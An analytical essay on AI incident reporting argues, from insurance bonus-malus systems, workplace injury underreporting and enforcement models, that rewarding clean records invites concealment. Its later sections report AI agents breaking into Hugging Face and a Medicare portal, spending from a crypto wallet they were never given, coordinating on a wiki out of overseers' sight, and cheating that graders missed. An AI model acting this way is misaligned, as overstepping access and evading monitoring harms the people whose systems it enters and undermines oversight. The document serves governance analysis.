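Some catastrophes may have no precursor that anyone can count. If a model hid dangerous aims until nobody could stop it, its record until then would look like a safe model's. A less capable model might reveal the same aims earlier, but a regulator could not rely on that. Harm can also build up from many events that each seem insignificant. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem in discussing which incidents companies should have to report.

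### What AI incident data can show

Many of these precursors fall outside legal reporting requirements. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by actual harm. California's definition, which New York has adopted, also covers some deception by a model before any harm occurs. The public AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring them in AI. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

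Even a developer that wanted to report every incident would have trouble counting them reliably. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If the same flaw lets 1,000 users past a safeguard, the developer could report one precursor or 1,000, and the estimated precursor rate would depend on that choice.

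Public totals are even harder to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls these counts severe underestimates. The totals aren't adjusted for how much people used AI, so they cannot show whether AI became more dangerous or was just used more. Many of the harms the paper describes, such as deepfake fraud and bad advice to children, also have little obvious connection to the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address.

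Nobody appears to have shown that a developer's minor incidents predict its later, more severe ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, although other safety-critical fields routinely use their incidents to make forecasts. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* found no earlier work that had tested criteria for escalating AI incidents against real cases.

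The mine study relied on 668 fatal events, so researchers could not repeat it for AI catastrophes. They could study a less severe outcome instead. For example, they could test whether unauthorised access and disabled monitoring predict costly security breaches the following year, after adjusting for how much each company uses AI agents. Half a dozen frontier developers would provide too little data, but thousands of other companies also use agents. A positive result would support giving some weight to a developer's precursor record, at least for catastrophes that begin with a security breach.

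## Bonus-malus systems and the incentive to hide claims

If a regulator gave weight to a developer's precursor record, the developer would gain by reporting fewer precursors. Motor insurers created the same incentive when they began rewarding drivers for years without a claim. Insurers in most of Europe and Asia use a bonus-malus system, which moves drivers to a lower premium class after claim-free years and a higher one after claims. To avoid a higher premium, some drivers pay for small accidents themselves instead of reporting them, a habit known as bonus hunger.

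### How the ladder works

A bonus-malus system sorts drivers into classes, each with its own premium, and sets a starting class for new drivers and rules for moving between classes (Lemaire, *Bonus-Malus Systems*, 1998). Brazil's had seven classes, with premiums from 100% of the base rate down to 65%. New drivers started at 100%, moved down one class after each claim-free year and moved up one class for each claim that was their fault. The size of the claim made no difference, and Lemaire found only one country, Korea, where it did.

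A driver's class next year depends only on this year's class and this year's claims, so the system forms a Markov chain. If the matrix M contains the probabilities of moving between classes, the long-run shares of time a driver spends in each class form the vector a that satisfies a = aM. A Brazilian driver who averages one claim in ten years would eventually spend 89% of the time in the cheapest class and pay 65.65% of the base rate on average, barely more than the minimum.

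Drivers cluster in the best classes because most years pass without a claim. In Belgium's 23-class system, a claim moved a driver up four or five classes, toward higher premiums, but the average driver had about one claim every ten years and moved down roughly nine classes in between. Lemaire calculated that each claim would have to move a driver up eight or nine classes to keep the system in balance. He thought no insurer could sell a policy with that penalty, and insurers raised the base rate instead.

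Actuaries usually set the premium for each class using Θ, the ratio of a driver's true claim rate to the average. Ragulina (2017), in *Bonus-malus systems with different claim types and varying deductibles*, gives the standard solution. For each class, the insurer chooses the relative premium r that minimises the expected squared difference between Θ and r, which is the average Θ of the drivers who end up in that class. This resembles a credibility factor, except that the insurer uses only the driver's class and not the full record.

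Insurers can also charge for the same risk twice. If young men already pay a higher base rate because they have more accidents, a bonus-malus scale shared by all drivers raises their premiums again when those accidents happen. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2019) analyse this problem in *Double-Counting Problem of the Bonus-Malus System*. A regulator could make the same mistake by giving developers heavier duties for working at the frontier, then adding more for the incidents that frontier work tends to produce.

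Suppose a simplified system has four classes, in which drivers pay 100%, 80%, 60% and 50% of a base premium of 1,000. A year without a claim moves a driver to the next lower premium, and any claim returns the driver to the 100% class. If the chance of a claim in any year is c, the driver spends a share (1 − c)³ of the time in the 50% class.

| Chance of a claim each year | Time in the best class | Average premium |
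|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 585 |
| 20% | 51% | 661 |

The second driver is twice as likely to claim but pays only 13% more. Real systems have the same weakness. Ideally, a driver with 10% more claims would pay 10% more, but Lemaire found that at ordinary claim rates only the new Swiss and Finnish systems raised that driver's premium by more than 4%. Elaborate ladders also sort drivers slowly. After 30 years, drivers on the Belgian ladder would still have about a fifth of the way to go before reaching their long-run spread across the classes, and no country had kept a system that long.

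### Sorting drivers and rewarding care

A bonus-malus system can serve to sort drivers by risk, which Lemaire considers the main objective, and to give them a reason to be careful.

A bonus-malus system can sort drivers by risk and give them a reason to drive carefully, but either effect can occur without the other. Suppose all drivers are equally skilled and differ only in luck. We then can't tell from a clean record who is safer, but a discount can still make everyone drive more carefully, because they would lose it after an accident. If drivers instead differ in skill but can't change how they drive, the system sorts them without preventing any accidents.

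A developer can therefore concede that five clean years barely distinguish it from a riskier company, and still argue for relief on the grounds that the prospect of it would make every developer more careful. This argument treats relief as a reward for behaviour, so it does not depend on the first premise, that the record separates safer developers from riskier ones, but still depends on the third, that the record matches what happened. Otherwise, a developer could earn the same reward by reporting fewer incidents instead of having fewer.

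### When it pays to hide a claim

On the four-class ladder, a driver in the best class who makes a claim pays 1,000, 800 and 600 over the next three years instead of 500 each year. The claim therefore costs 500 + 300 + 100 = 900 in extra premiums. If the damage is less than 900, the driver saves money by paying for it and not filing a claim.

| Premium this year | Next three years without a claim | Next three years after a claim | Hide losses below |
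|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800, 600, 500 | 1,000, 800, 600 | 500 |
| 800 | 600, 500, 500 | 1,000, 800, 600 | 800 |
| 600 | 500, 500, 500 | 1,000, 800, 600 | 900 |
| 500 | 500, 500, 500 | 1,000, 800, 600 | 900 |

Drivers with good records have the most to lose by reporting, so theirs are the records that leave out the largest losses.

These thresholds assume that the driver makes no more claims. If the driver in the best class has a 10% chance of making another claim each year, the expected cost of reporting falls from 900 to about 850, since a later claim might have raised the driver's premium anyway. A driver who cares less about future payments than present ones will also find it worthwhile to report smaller losses.

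Lemaire had worked out a general method in the 1970s, in *La soif du bonus* ("the thirst for the bonus"). It looks for a threshold in each class, below which the driver does not report a loss. The calculation starts with a driver who reports everything and works out the expected lifetime cost of being in each class, including future premiums and any losses the driver pays personally. For a loss at the start of the year, the threshold in class i is then

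xᵢ = β Σₖ pₖ [v(Tₖ₊₁(i)) − v(Tₖ(i))],

where β is the value today of a payment of 1 next year, pₖ is the probability of reporting k more claims this year, Tₖ(i) is next year's class after k claims, and v is the lifetime cost from that class onwards. The bracket is the extra cost of having one more claim on the record. The new thresholds change which losses the driver will report in future, and therefore the lifetime costs, so the actuary repeats both steps until the thresholds settle.

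Lemaire calculated the best strategy for motorists on the 18-class ladder that Belgium had introduced in 1971. A private motorist with 0.21 accidents a year who followed it would hide 41% of them and report only 0.124 a year. This would raise the motorist's time in the best class from 46% to 72%. To estimate the sizes of losses, Lemaire had to use accidents from 1970, because motorists hiding claims to protect their discounts had visibly distorted the later figures.

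For the later 23-class system, he calculated thresholds from 38% to 458% of the average premium. The highest applied to drivers near the top of the scale who had gone three years without a claim. A special rule moved these drivers to a much cheaper class after a fourth clean year, so a claim just before then was very expensive. Similarly, if a rule granted relief after exactly five clean years, a developer would lose the most by reporting an incident in the fifth year.

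*To report or not to report* (Enzi and Thonhauser, 2026) studies how the decision to report a claim changes over time. In its model, a policyholder who reports a claim immediately moves to a more expensive class and returns to the cheaper one after two years without a report. The policyholder again reports only losses above a threshold. In a numerical example with a five-year contract, the threshold for a policyholder in the cheaper class falls towards the end, when there is less time left to benefit from the lower premium. Very small losses still go unreported. Similarly, a developer that expected a relief scheme to end soon would gain less by hiding an incident.

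### Fewer accidents or fewer reports

These calculations show what a perfectly rational driver would do. To find out what drivers actually do, economists have to separate two effects of a discount, both of which reduce claims. *Ex ante* moral hazard is a change in how carefully people drive, and *ex post* moral hazard is a change in which losses they report.

*Better Safe than Sorry?* (Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil, 2008) found strong evidence that Dutch drivers made fewer car insurance claims when claiming cost them more. It used data on 123,169 contracts with 23,396 at-fault claims. Under the Dutch bonus-malus system, making one claim changes the cost of making another, usually raising it for drivers in the best classes and lowering it for those in the worst. A driver's underlying risk should not change in this pattern, so a matching change in claims is evidence that drivers respond to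 the cost.

At least part of the response was in what drivers reported. The insurer let drivers withdraw a claim within six months and keep their class. Before Abbring and colleagues narrowed their sample, it included 34,491 at-fault claims, of which drivers had withdrawn 2,463, or 7%. The evidence varies by country, however. Abbring and Chiappori, in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, found no sign of moral hazard in French car insurance.

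Gong (2017), in *Ex Post Moral Hazard in Automobile Insurance Markets with Experience Rating*, estimated the number of hidden accidents among 5,000 cars in a province of northeast China between 2007 and 2013. All the drivers had the same compulsory insurance. Their premiums were 100%, 90%, 80% or 70% of the base rate, and a claim returned them to 100%. Drivers usually report large losses, so Gong used these to estimate the full range of losses and infer how many small ones went unreported.

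By this estimate, drivers hid 24% of their accidents, and those in the best class hid about 40%. The hidden accidents made up only about 5% of losses by value. The discounts also made drivers more careful, and Gong concluded that they left policyholders better off, mainly by reducing accidents. The reward therefore seems to have worked, although the claims record made the improvement look larger than it was. Gong also cites a Canadian study by Robinson and Zheng, which attributed 25–45% of the reported fall in car accidents between 1990 and 2005 to drivers not reporting accidents.

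An insurer can tolerate policyholders hiding small claims to keep their discounts ("bonus hunger"), since it does not have to pay for losses that nobody reports. Lemaire compares moderate bonus hunger to a small deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder pays). Having fewer claims to process also saves the insurer administrative work. If AI developers hid small incidents in the same way, a regulator would lose information it needed, since small incidents are the most useful part of a developer's record and also the easiest to hide.

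The earlier example of careful and careless drivers shows roughly how much information is lost when drivers hide accidents. With 0.05 and 0.2 accidents a year, five clean years were 2.1 times as likely for the careful driver. That ratio falls to 1.6 if both drivers hide 40% of their accidents, and to 1.4 if only the careless driver does. If the careless driver hides more than three-quarters and the careful one reports everything, a clean record becomes evidence of carelessness. An insurer that knew these shares could adjust for them, but a regulator of six developers would have little data to estimate them.

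### Making it cheaper to report

Insurers can reduce bonus hunger by penalising small claims less. Ragulina describes systems that divide claims into types by size, with larger claims moving the driver up more classes. If a small claim moved drivers up only one class on the four-class ladder, a driver in the best class would pay just 100 extra, and so would hide only losses below 100. But a regulator could not sort AI incidents by cost alone, because an agent that got past several safeguards without doing damage might be a more important warning than an expensive outage.

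Drivers can also escape a penalty by changing insurer. Belgian drivers who switched had to bring a certificate showing their class and recent claims, and Chinese insurers share claims histories. Another remedy is to replace part of the higher premium with a deductible that rises with the driver's class. The driver has to pay it after an accident even if they then change insurer. In Ragulina's version, the deductible also depends on the type of claim. But drivers have no reason to report a loss smaller than the deductible.

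Germany had a more useful rule for a regulator to copy. A driver could report an accident, repay the insurer for it and keep the discount. For claims up to 1,000 marks, the insurer had to tell the driver about this option. The Dutch right to withdraw a claim worked in much the same way. Under both rules, the insurer still learned about the accident even though the driver kept the discount. A regulator could similarly let a developer keep its status after promptly reporting a minor incident, and still use the report to assess risk.

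*A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (Xiang, Neufeld and colleagues, 2021) adapted the ladder to companies facing cyberattacks. In the model, a company decides each year how much to spend on security and, at year's end, whether to claim for its losses. A numerical experiment showed that a well-designed contract could both give the company enough reason to invest in security and benefit the insurer.

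This is closer to AI than motor insurance is, but two features of the model fit frontier developers badly. It draws every year's losses from the same distribution, whereas a developer's next AI model may be dangerous in new ways. Each security measure in the model also reduces a loss by at most a fixed amount, which would make little difference to a catastrophe.

### Harrington's two groups

Regulators can also reward firms with good records by inspecting them less often. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) provides the standard model. It addresses a puzzle that *Regulatory dealing* summarises. Firms comply with American environmental rules much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying.

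In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects the good group rarely and the bad group often. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the bad group, and it can return after an inspector finds it complying.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $100,000 a year and the law caps the fine at $150,000. The regulator inspects 20% of the good group and 50% of the bad group each year, and a firm in the bad group returns to the good group once it passes one inspection. The firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

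In the bad group, the expected fine is $75,000, so a firm that thought only about this year would save $25,000 by breaking the rules. But being in the good group is worth about $96,000 more over the long run than being in the bad group. Complying gives the firm a 50% chance of moving there next year, which is worth about $43,000 today. That is more than the $25,000 it would save by breaking the rules, so the firm complies.

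Such a firm spends about 29% of its time in the bad group, where it complies, and the regulator inspects it in about 29% of years. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly, the expected fine would be about $43,000 and the firm would never comply.

The argument doesn't require firms to differ, so the weakness of a short record as evidence doesn't count against it. This makes it the best incentive argument for relief. But in this example the firm breaks the rules whenever it is in the good group. Its expected fine there is only $30,000, and the risk of demotion adds about $17,000, so breaking the rules still costs far less than complying. The firm wants to return to the good group because breaking the rules costs less there.

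Relief could fix this if good status brought a benefit of its own, such as a faster review. Let b be the yearly value of that benefit, c the cost of compliance, F the fine, β the discount factor, and p₁ and p₂ the inspection rates in the good and bad groups. A firm that would comply in the bad group will also comply in the good group if

c ≤ p₁(F + βD), where D = b/(1 − β(1 − p₂)).

Here D is the long-run cost of demotion. In the example, b must be at least $214,000 a year. If the regulator cuts the inspection rate for the good group from 20% to 5%, that minimum rises to $1.13 million, because the firm is less likely to lose its status for breaking the rules. Rarer inspections therefore weaken the incentive that good status is meant to provide, but a faster review does not if inspections continue at the same rate.

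Later work gives some reason for caution about Harrington's model. Raymond (1999) showed that its results depend heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved laboratory participants between two inspection groups and found that their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

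### When the first offence is a catastrophe

The regulator in Harrington's model can catch violations, demote the firms responsible, and tolerate the harm done in the meantime. All three are harder when a developer's first serious failure could be catastrophic.

The strength of the incentive depends on which events end a developer's regulatory relief. Suppose relief is worth $100 million a year, and a developer that loses it goes without it for ten years, losing $1 billion in total. If only a catastrophe ends the relief, and carelessness raises the chance of one from 0.1% to 1% a year, carelessness costs the developer an expected $9 million a year. A developer with no other reason to take precautions would save money by skipping any that cost more than that. If relief instead ends when inspectors catch the carelessness itself, and they have a 20% chance of doing so each year, the expected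 cost is $200 million a year. To work as an incentive, relief should therefore depend on safety practices that inspectors can check often, rather than on the absence of catastrophes.

The more valuable the relief, however, the more a developer gains by hiding problems. Losing the relief would cost this developer $1 billion, so it would hide an incident unless the penalty for concealment exceeded $1 billion × (1 − d)/d, where d is the chance of discovery. That threshold is $1 billion when the chance of discovery is 50% and $111 million when it is 90%, both far above the $3 million maximum penalty in New York and Illinois.

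Demotion also works only if it comes before the serious harm. If a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and inspectors catch 20% of careless developers a year, about one careless developer in 21 would cause a catastrophe before being caught. If relief cut the detection rate to 5%, about one in six would. In Harrington's model, long periods of undetected violation can be tolerable when the harm is a modest amount of extra pollution, which the regulator can stop later by moving the firm to the bad group.

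The threat of demotion, like liability, does little to deter a disaster that would ruin the company anyway. A motorist who causes an accident will still need insurance next year, but a bankrupt developer would have no use for a faster review or a lower premium.

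## Unreported incidents in companies and AI laboratories

Drivers protect an insurance discount by not reporting accidents. An AI developer could likewise hide incidents it knows about, but it could also keep a clean record by classifying incidents as too minor to report or by not looking for them. Suppose AI agents escape from their test environments at three companies, and the regulator receives no reports. One company told its staff to say nothing, another logged the escape as a routine software fault, and the third never read its logs.

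Penalties for concealment mainly deter companies that tell their staff to say nothing about an incident, because those companies knowingly break a rule and any of those staff could expose them. A company that logs an incident as a routine fault can argue that the rule was vague. A company that never reads its logs may have broken no rule, and its employees know of nothing to expose.

### When a clean record favours the worse developer

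Suppose a safer developer averages two incidents a year and reports 90% of them, while a more dangerous one averages six and reports 10%. If incidents are independent, λ is a developer's incident rate and r is the share it reports, then the chance of a year with no reports is e^(−rλ):

- safer developer: e^(−0.9 × 2) = e^(−1.8) ≈ 17%
- more dangerous developer: e^(−0.1 × 6) = e^(−0.6) ≈ 55%

A year with no reported incidents is therefore about 3 times as likely for the more dangerous developer as for the safer one. If both had reported 90% of their incidents, such a year would have been 37 times as likely for the safer developer.

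A longer record makes the mistake worse, because extra years only improve the estimate of rλ, the rate of reported incidents. Five clean years favour the more dangerous developer by about 400 to 1.

In practice the regulator would not know either reporting rate. Suppose it thinks that any developer, safe or dangerous, is equally likely to report 90% or 10% of its incidents. A clean year is then only 1.8 times as likely for the safer developer as for the more dangerous one. But it is eight times as likely for a developer that reports 10% of its incidents as for one that reports 90%, so it is much stronger evidence about reporting than about safety. After a clean year, the regulator should be 89% sure that the developer reports only 10% of its incidents.

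This is a problem mainly for a record of precursors, since catastrophes are hard to hide.

### Unreported injuries at work

Workplace injuries provide the best evidence of how much a safety record can leave out. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to managers or to workers' compensation. The range is wide partly because the studies asked different questions. The 20% comes from a study that asked carpentry apprentices about any work injury they had ever had, while the 91% is the share of nursing-home workers with recent back pain who had not claimed compensation for it.

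Workers were more likely to report serious injuries than minor ones. Among Michigan workers with a diagnosed repetitive-strain condition, 74% filed no compensation claim, compared with 25% of those who missed more than a week of work. Workers stayed silent for reasons that included fear, the effort of reporting, and a belief that the injury was minor or part of the job. The carpentry apprentices reported injuries less often where employers disciplined injured workers, though the review does not link employers' rewards for injury-free work to lower reporting.

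Kyung and colleagues left out cases in which the worker told the employer but the employer did not pass the report on. Both problems affect official totals. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that the main federal survey of American employers misses 20–70% of the cases that appear in workers' compensation data. The compensation data are incomplete too. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* describes a study that matched individual cases from the two sources in six states. It found that compensation systems had missed more than 180,000 injuries that caused lost working time, the federal survey had missed almost 340,000, and both had missed about 69,000.

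Researchers can estimate how many injuries are missing from two lists by measuring how much the lists overlap, a method called capture–recapture. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared one register of 70,063 injuries with another of 44,075. The two had 31,189 in common, so the smaller register contained about 45% of the injuries on the larger one. If the registers are independent, the smaller one should also contain about 45% of all injuries. That would put the total at roughly 99,000, with about 16,000 on neither register. After adjusting for age, sex and country of birth, the study estimated 13,522 such missing injuries. Under-reporting was 50% higher among workers in insecure jobs than among those in standard employment.

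A regulator could apply the same method to AI incidents by comparing a developer's reports with incidents that outsiders found, such as the owners of hacked websites. If the developer had already reported six out of ten such incidents, its estimated reporting rate would be 60%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 88%. The estimate would probably also be too high, because outsiders tend to notice the conspicuous incidents that a developer is most likely to find too.

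### Does experience rating make under-reporting worse?

Many workers' compensation systems use experience rating, so they show how firms respond when a clean record saves them money. In 2004 Ontario substantially strengthened experience rating for all firms. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* examined data on 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and found that the change was associated with declines in seven measures, including total claims, lost-time claims and permanent impairment claims.

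All seven measures depend on claims, so a firm could improve them either by preventing injuries or by discouraging workers from claiming. The fall in permanent impairments is some evidence of prevention, since such impairments are harder to hide than sprains. But the change applied to every firm at once, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that reduced claims in those years.

Dutch evidence also suggests that the incentive has some effect. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?* cites earlier work by De Groot and Koning, who found that more employees of small firms went on to disability insurance when the Netherlands stopped experience rating for those firms in 2003. They found no effect when experience rating returned in 2008, perhaps because employers by then had to cover two years of sick pay anyway.

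Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) surveyed firms in Quebec for *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices*. They found that experience rating was associated with more effort on both safety and claims management, which can include contesting claims.

Some employers discourage workers from reporting injuries or claiming benefits. IWH (2021), a briefing from Canada's Institute for Work & Health, defines any employer action meant to do this as claim suppression. An earlier IWH briefing also includes actions that cause an injury's severity or the time lost to be understated. An AI developer might similarly classify an incident below the reporting threshold. According to IWH's *Experience rating*, a study in British Columbia found that workers commonly failed to claim, and *Claim Suppression Review* (2022) interprets the same study as evidence of significant suppression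 by employers. The US Government Accountability Office lists programmes that reward low injury rates among the common reasons workers don't report injuries, according to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*.

These studies make it likely that underreporting explains part of a fall in claims, but they do not establish how much. A regulator that rewarded AI developers for fewer reported incidents should therefore expect some of the drop to come from incidents that went unreported.

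### Why a company might report, or might not look

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a violator, such as a company, that weighs the cost of reporting its violation against the risk of being caught. If the fine is F and the regulator finds a fraction p of unreported violations, a violator that stays silent expects to pay pF on average. If the regulator charges those who report slightly less than pF, violators prefer to report. They still expect to pay almost as much as before, so the rule deters almost as many violations. The regulator also no longer has to investigate the companies that come forward.

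With a fine of $1 million and a 30% chance of discovery, a company would report if doing so cost less than $300,000. Regulatory relief changes this calculation. Suppose a recorded incident also costs the company relief worth R, whoever reports it. The company will report only if its fine for a reported violation, s, satisfies

s + R ≤ p(F + R), or s ≤ pF − (1 − p)R.

If the relief is worth $1 million, s has to be −$400,000, so waiving the fine would not be enough and the regulator would have to pay the company $400,000 for each report. South Australia and Tasmania have introduced financial incentives for employers to report injuries early. Lane, Gray and colleagues (2018) studied these incentives using 1.47 million claims. But a regulator of AI developers could get the same result for less money by letting a developer keep its relief after a prompt report, as German motorists could keep their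 discount after repaying a claim.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know about their violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, consider companies that have to investigate to discover theirs. A company that audits itself may discover pollution it can fix, but it also creates evidence that a regulator can use against it. Raising the penalty for concealment doesn't solve this problem, because a company that doesn't investigate has no findings to conceal.

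Suppose a developer's logs contain ten incidents a year, each of which would cost it $1 million in lost relief if it became known. Outsiders would discover one in 20. If the developer ignores its logs, it expects to lose $500,000. If it reads them and reports all ten incidents, it loses $10 million. Honest monitoring would leave the developer better off only if it brought more than $9.5 million in other benefits, such as fixing faults early.

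Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that a regulator could correct the incentive by making fines depend on how hard a company had looked for violations. Because regulators often cannot observe that effort, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed substitutes, including whether the company disclosed the violation and whether it fixed the cause. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), they examined a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduced penalties for companies that audited themselves and disclosed what they found. The disclosed violations were typically minor compared with those the agency detected. An AI developer might similarly report many trivial incidents to look open while leaving out serious ones.

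### Protected reports in aviation

Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem by separating incident reports from punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

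The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their identities before sharing what it learns. A pilot who breaks a rule can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence by reporting it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the Federal Aviation Administration has found in violation within the past five years.

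NASA has received more than two million reports, but it warns users not to treat their number as a measure of how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report. A rise might mean more danger or more willingness to report. This ambiguity is acceptable when the aim is to find hazards, but it makes the reports unsuitable for deciding which airline deserves relief. If airlines with fewer reports got lighter inspections, their managers would have a reason to discourage reporting, and NASA would learn of fewer hazards.

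### What AI developers must report

AI incident reporting has mostly developed as a legal duty, without this kind of protection. The table is based largely on Kodama and Chen's guide to these rules, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The European fines come from the AI Act.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; a catastrophic risk that materialises; a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
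| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | The state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | European AI Office | As above |
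| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days | European AI Office | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office | As above |

The European rules require more after the first report. While an incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, followed by a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must analyse the root cause and set out the chain of events, which would help a regulator judge how close the incident came to something worse. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could also face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, but only $1 million for a violation in California. California's fine applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must report too.

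These duties do little about a developer that never looks for incidents, because the reporting deadlines don't start until it finds one. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Europe's when it becomes aware that its model was involved.

### OpenAI's late discoveries

OpenAI's disclosures suggest how many incidents a developer can overlook. In July 2026 it revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 16 September it published six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. Misalignment here means that a model ignored instructions or did something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted.

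*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public. The four incidents it added that week all happened in June, but it did not know about three of them until August or September. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its published incidents at the end of June would have missed most of these cases.

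In one of them, a model researching a question got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The separate AI model that OpenAI used to grade the work did not consistently flag the behaviour. In another case, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

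Overlooking incidents during training may also cause more of them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a scoring program that fails to detect cheating still rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. A developer that doesn't check for incidents could therefore have both a cleaner record and a more dangerous model.

OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This implies that some of that traffic was previously unmonitored, so the late discoveries may be due as much to OpenAI's new monitoring as to how its models behaved in May and June.

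### The Medicare breach and the German wiki

The breach of an Australian government website was discovered late and reported slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

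On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News (2026).

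The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days, almost twice the longest deadline in the table. Probably none of those deadlines applied, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. OpenAI may also have been unaware of the breach for up to 54 days, and during that time even a strict deadline counted from discovery would have made no difference.

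OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to coordinate with one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts on it. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. She points out that the European Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the incident fits neither category cleanly. Agents coordinating without their developer's knowledge could plausibly be a precursor to loss of control, yet a developer could leave such an incident off its official record without clearly breaking a rule.

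### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Much of what a regulator learns depends on employees who feel able to speak. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more specific reason.

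The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. Their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

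The public accounts do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information even from people who share it to improve safety. But the effect on reporting depends on what the remaining employees believe, and fear was a common reason people in the workplace studies stayed silent. SB 53 protects certain employees who report evidence of catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. Kodama and Chen do not mention outside evaluators such as METR in their summary of those protections.

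### What relief would do to disclosure

OpenAI has published 19 cases. A competitor that never reviewed its past runs could have had just as many incidents and published none. If a regulator granted relief based on the number of reported incidents, it would favor the competitor over OpenAI because only OpenAI had done a review.

Supporters of relief could point out that OpenAI published these cases without any such reward, so developers must have other reasons to be open. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI could narrow it or stop using it. Relief was worth $100 million a year in the previous section's example, and few of a company's reasons to publish an embarrassing report voluntarily are likely to be worth that much.

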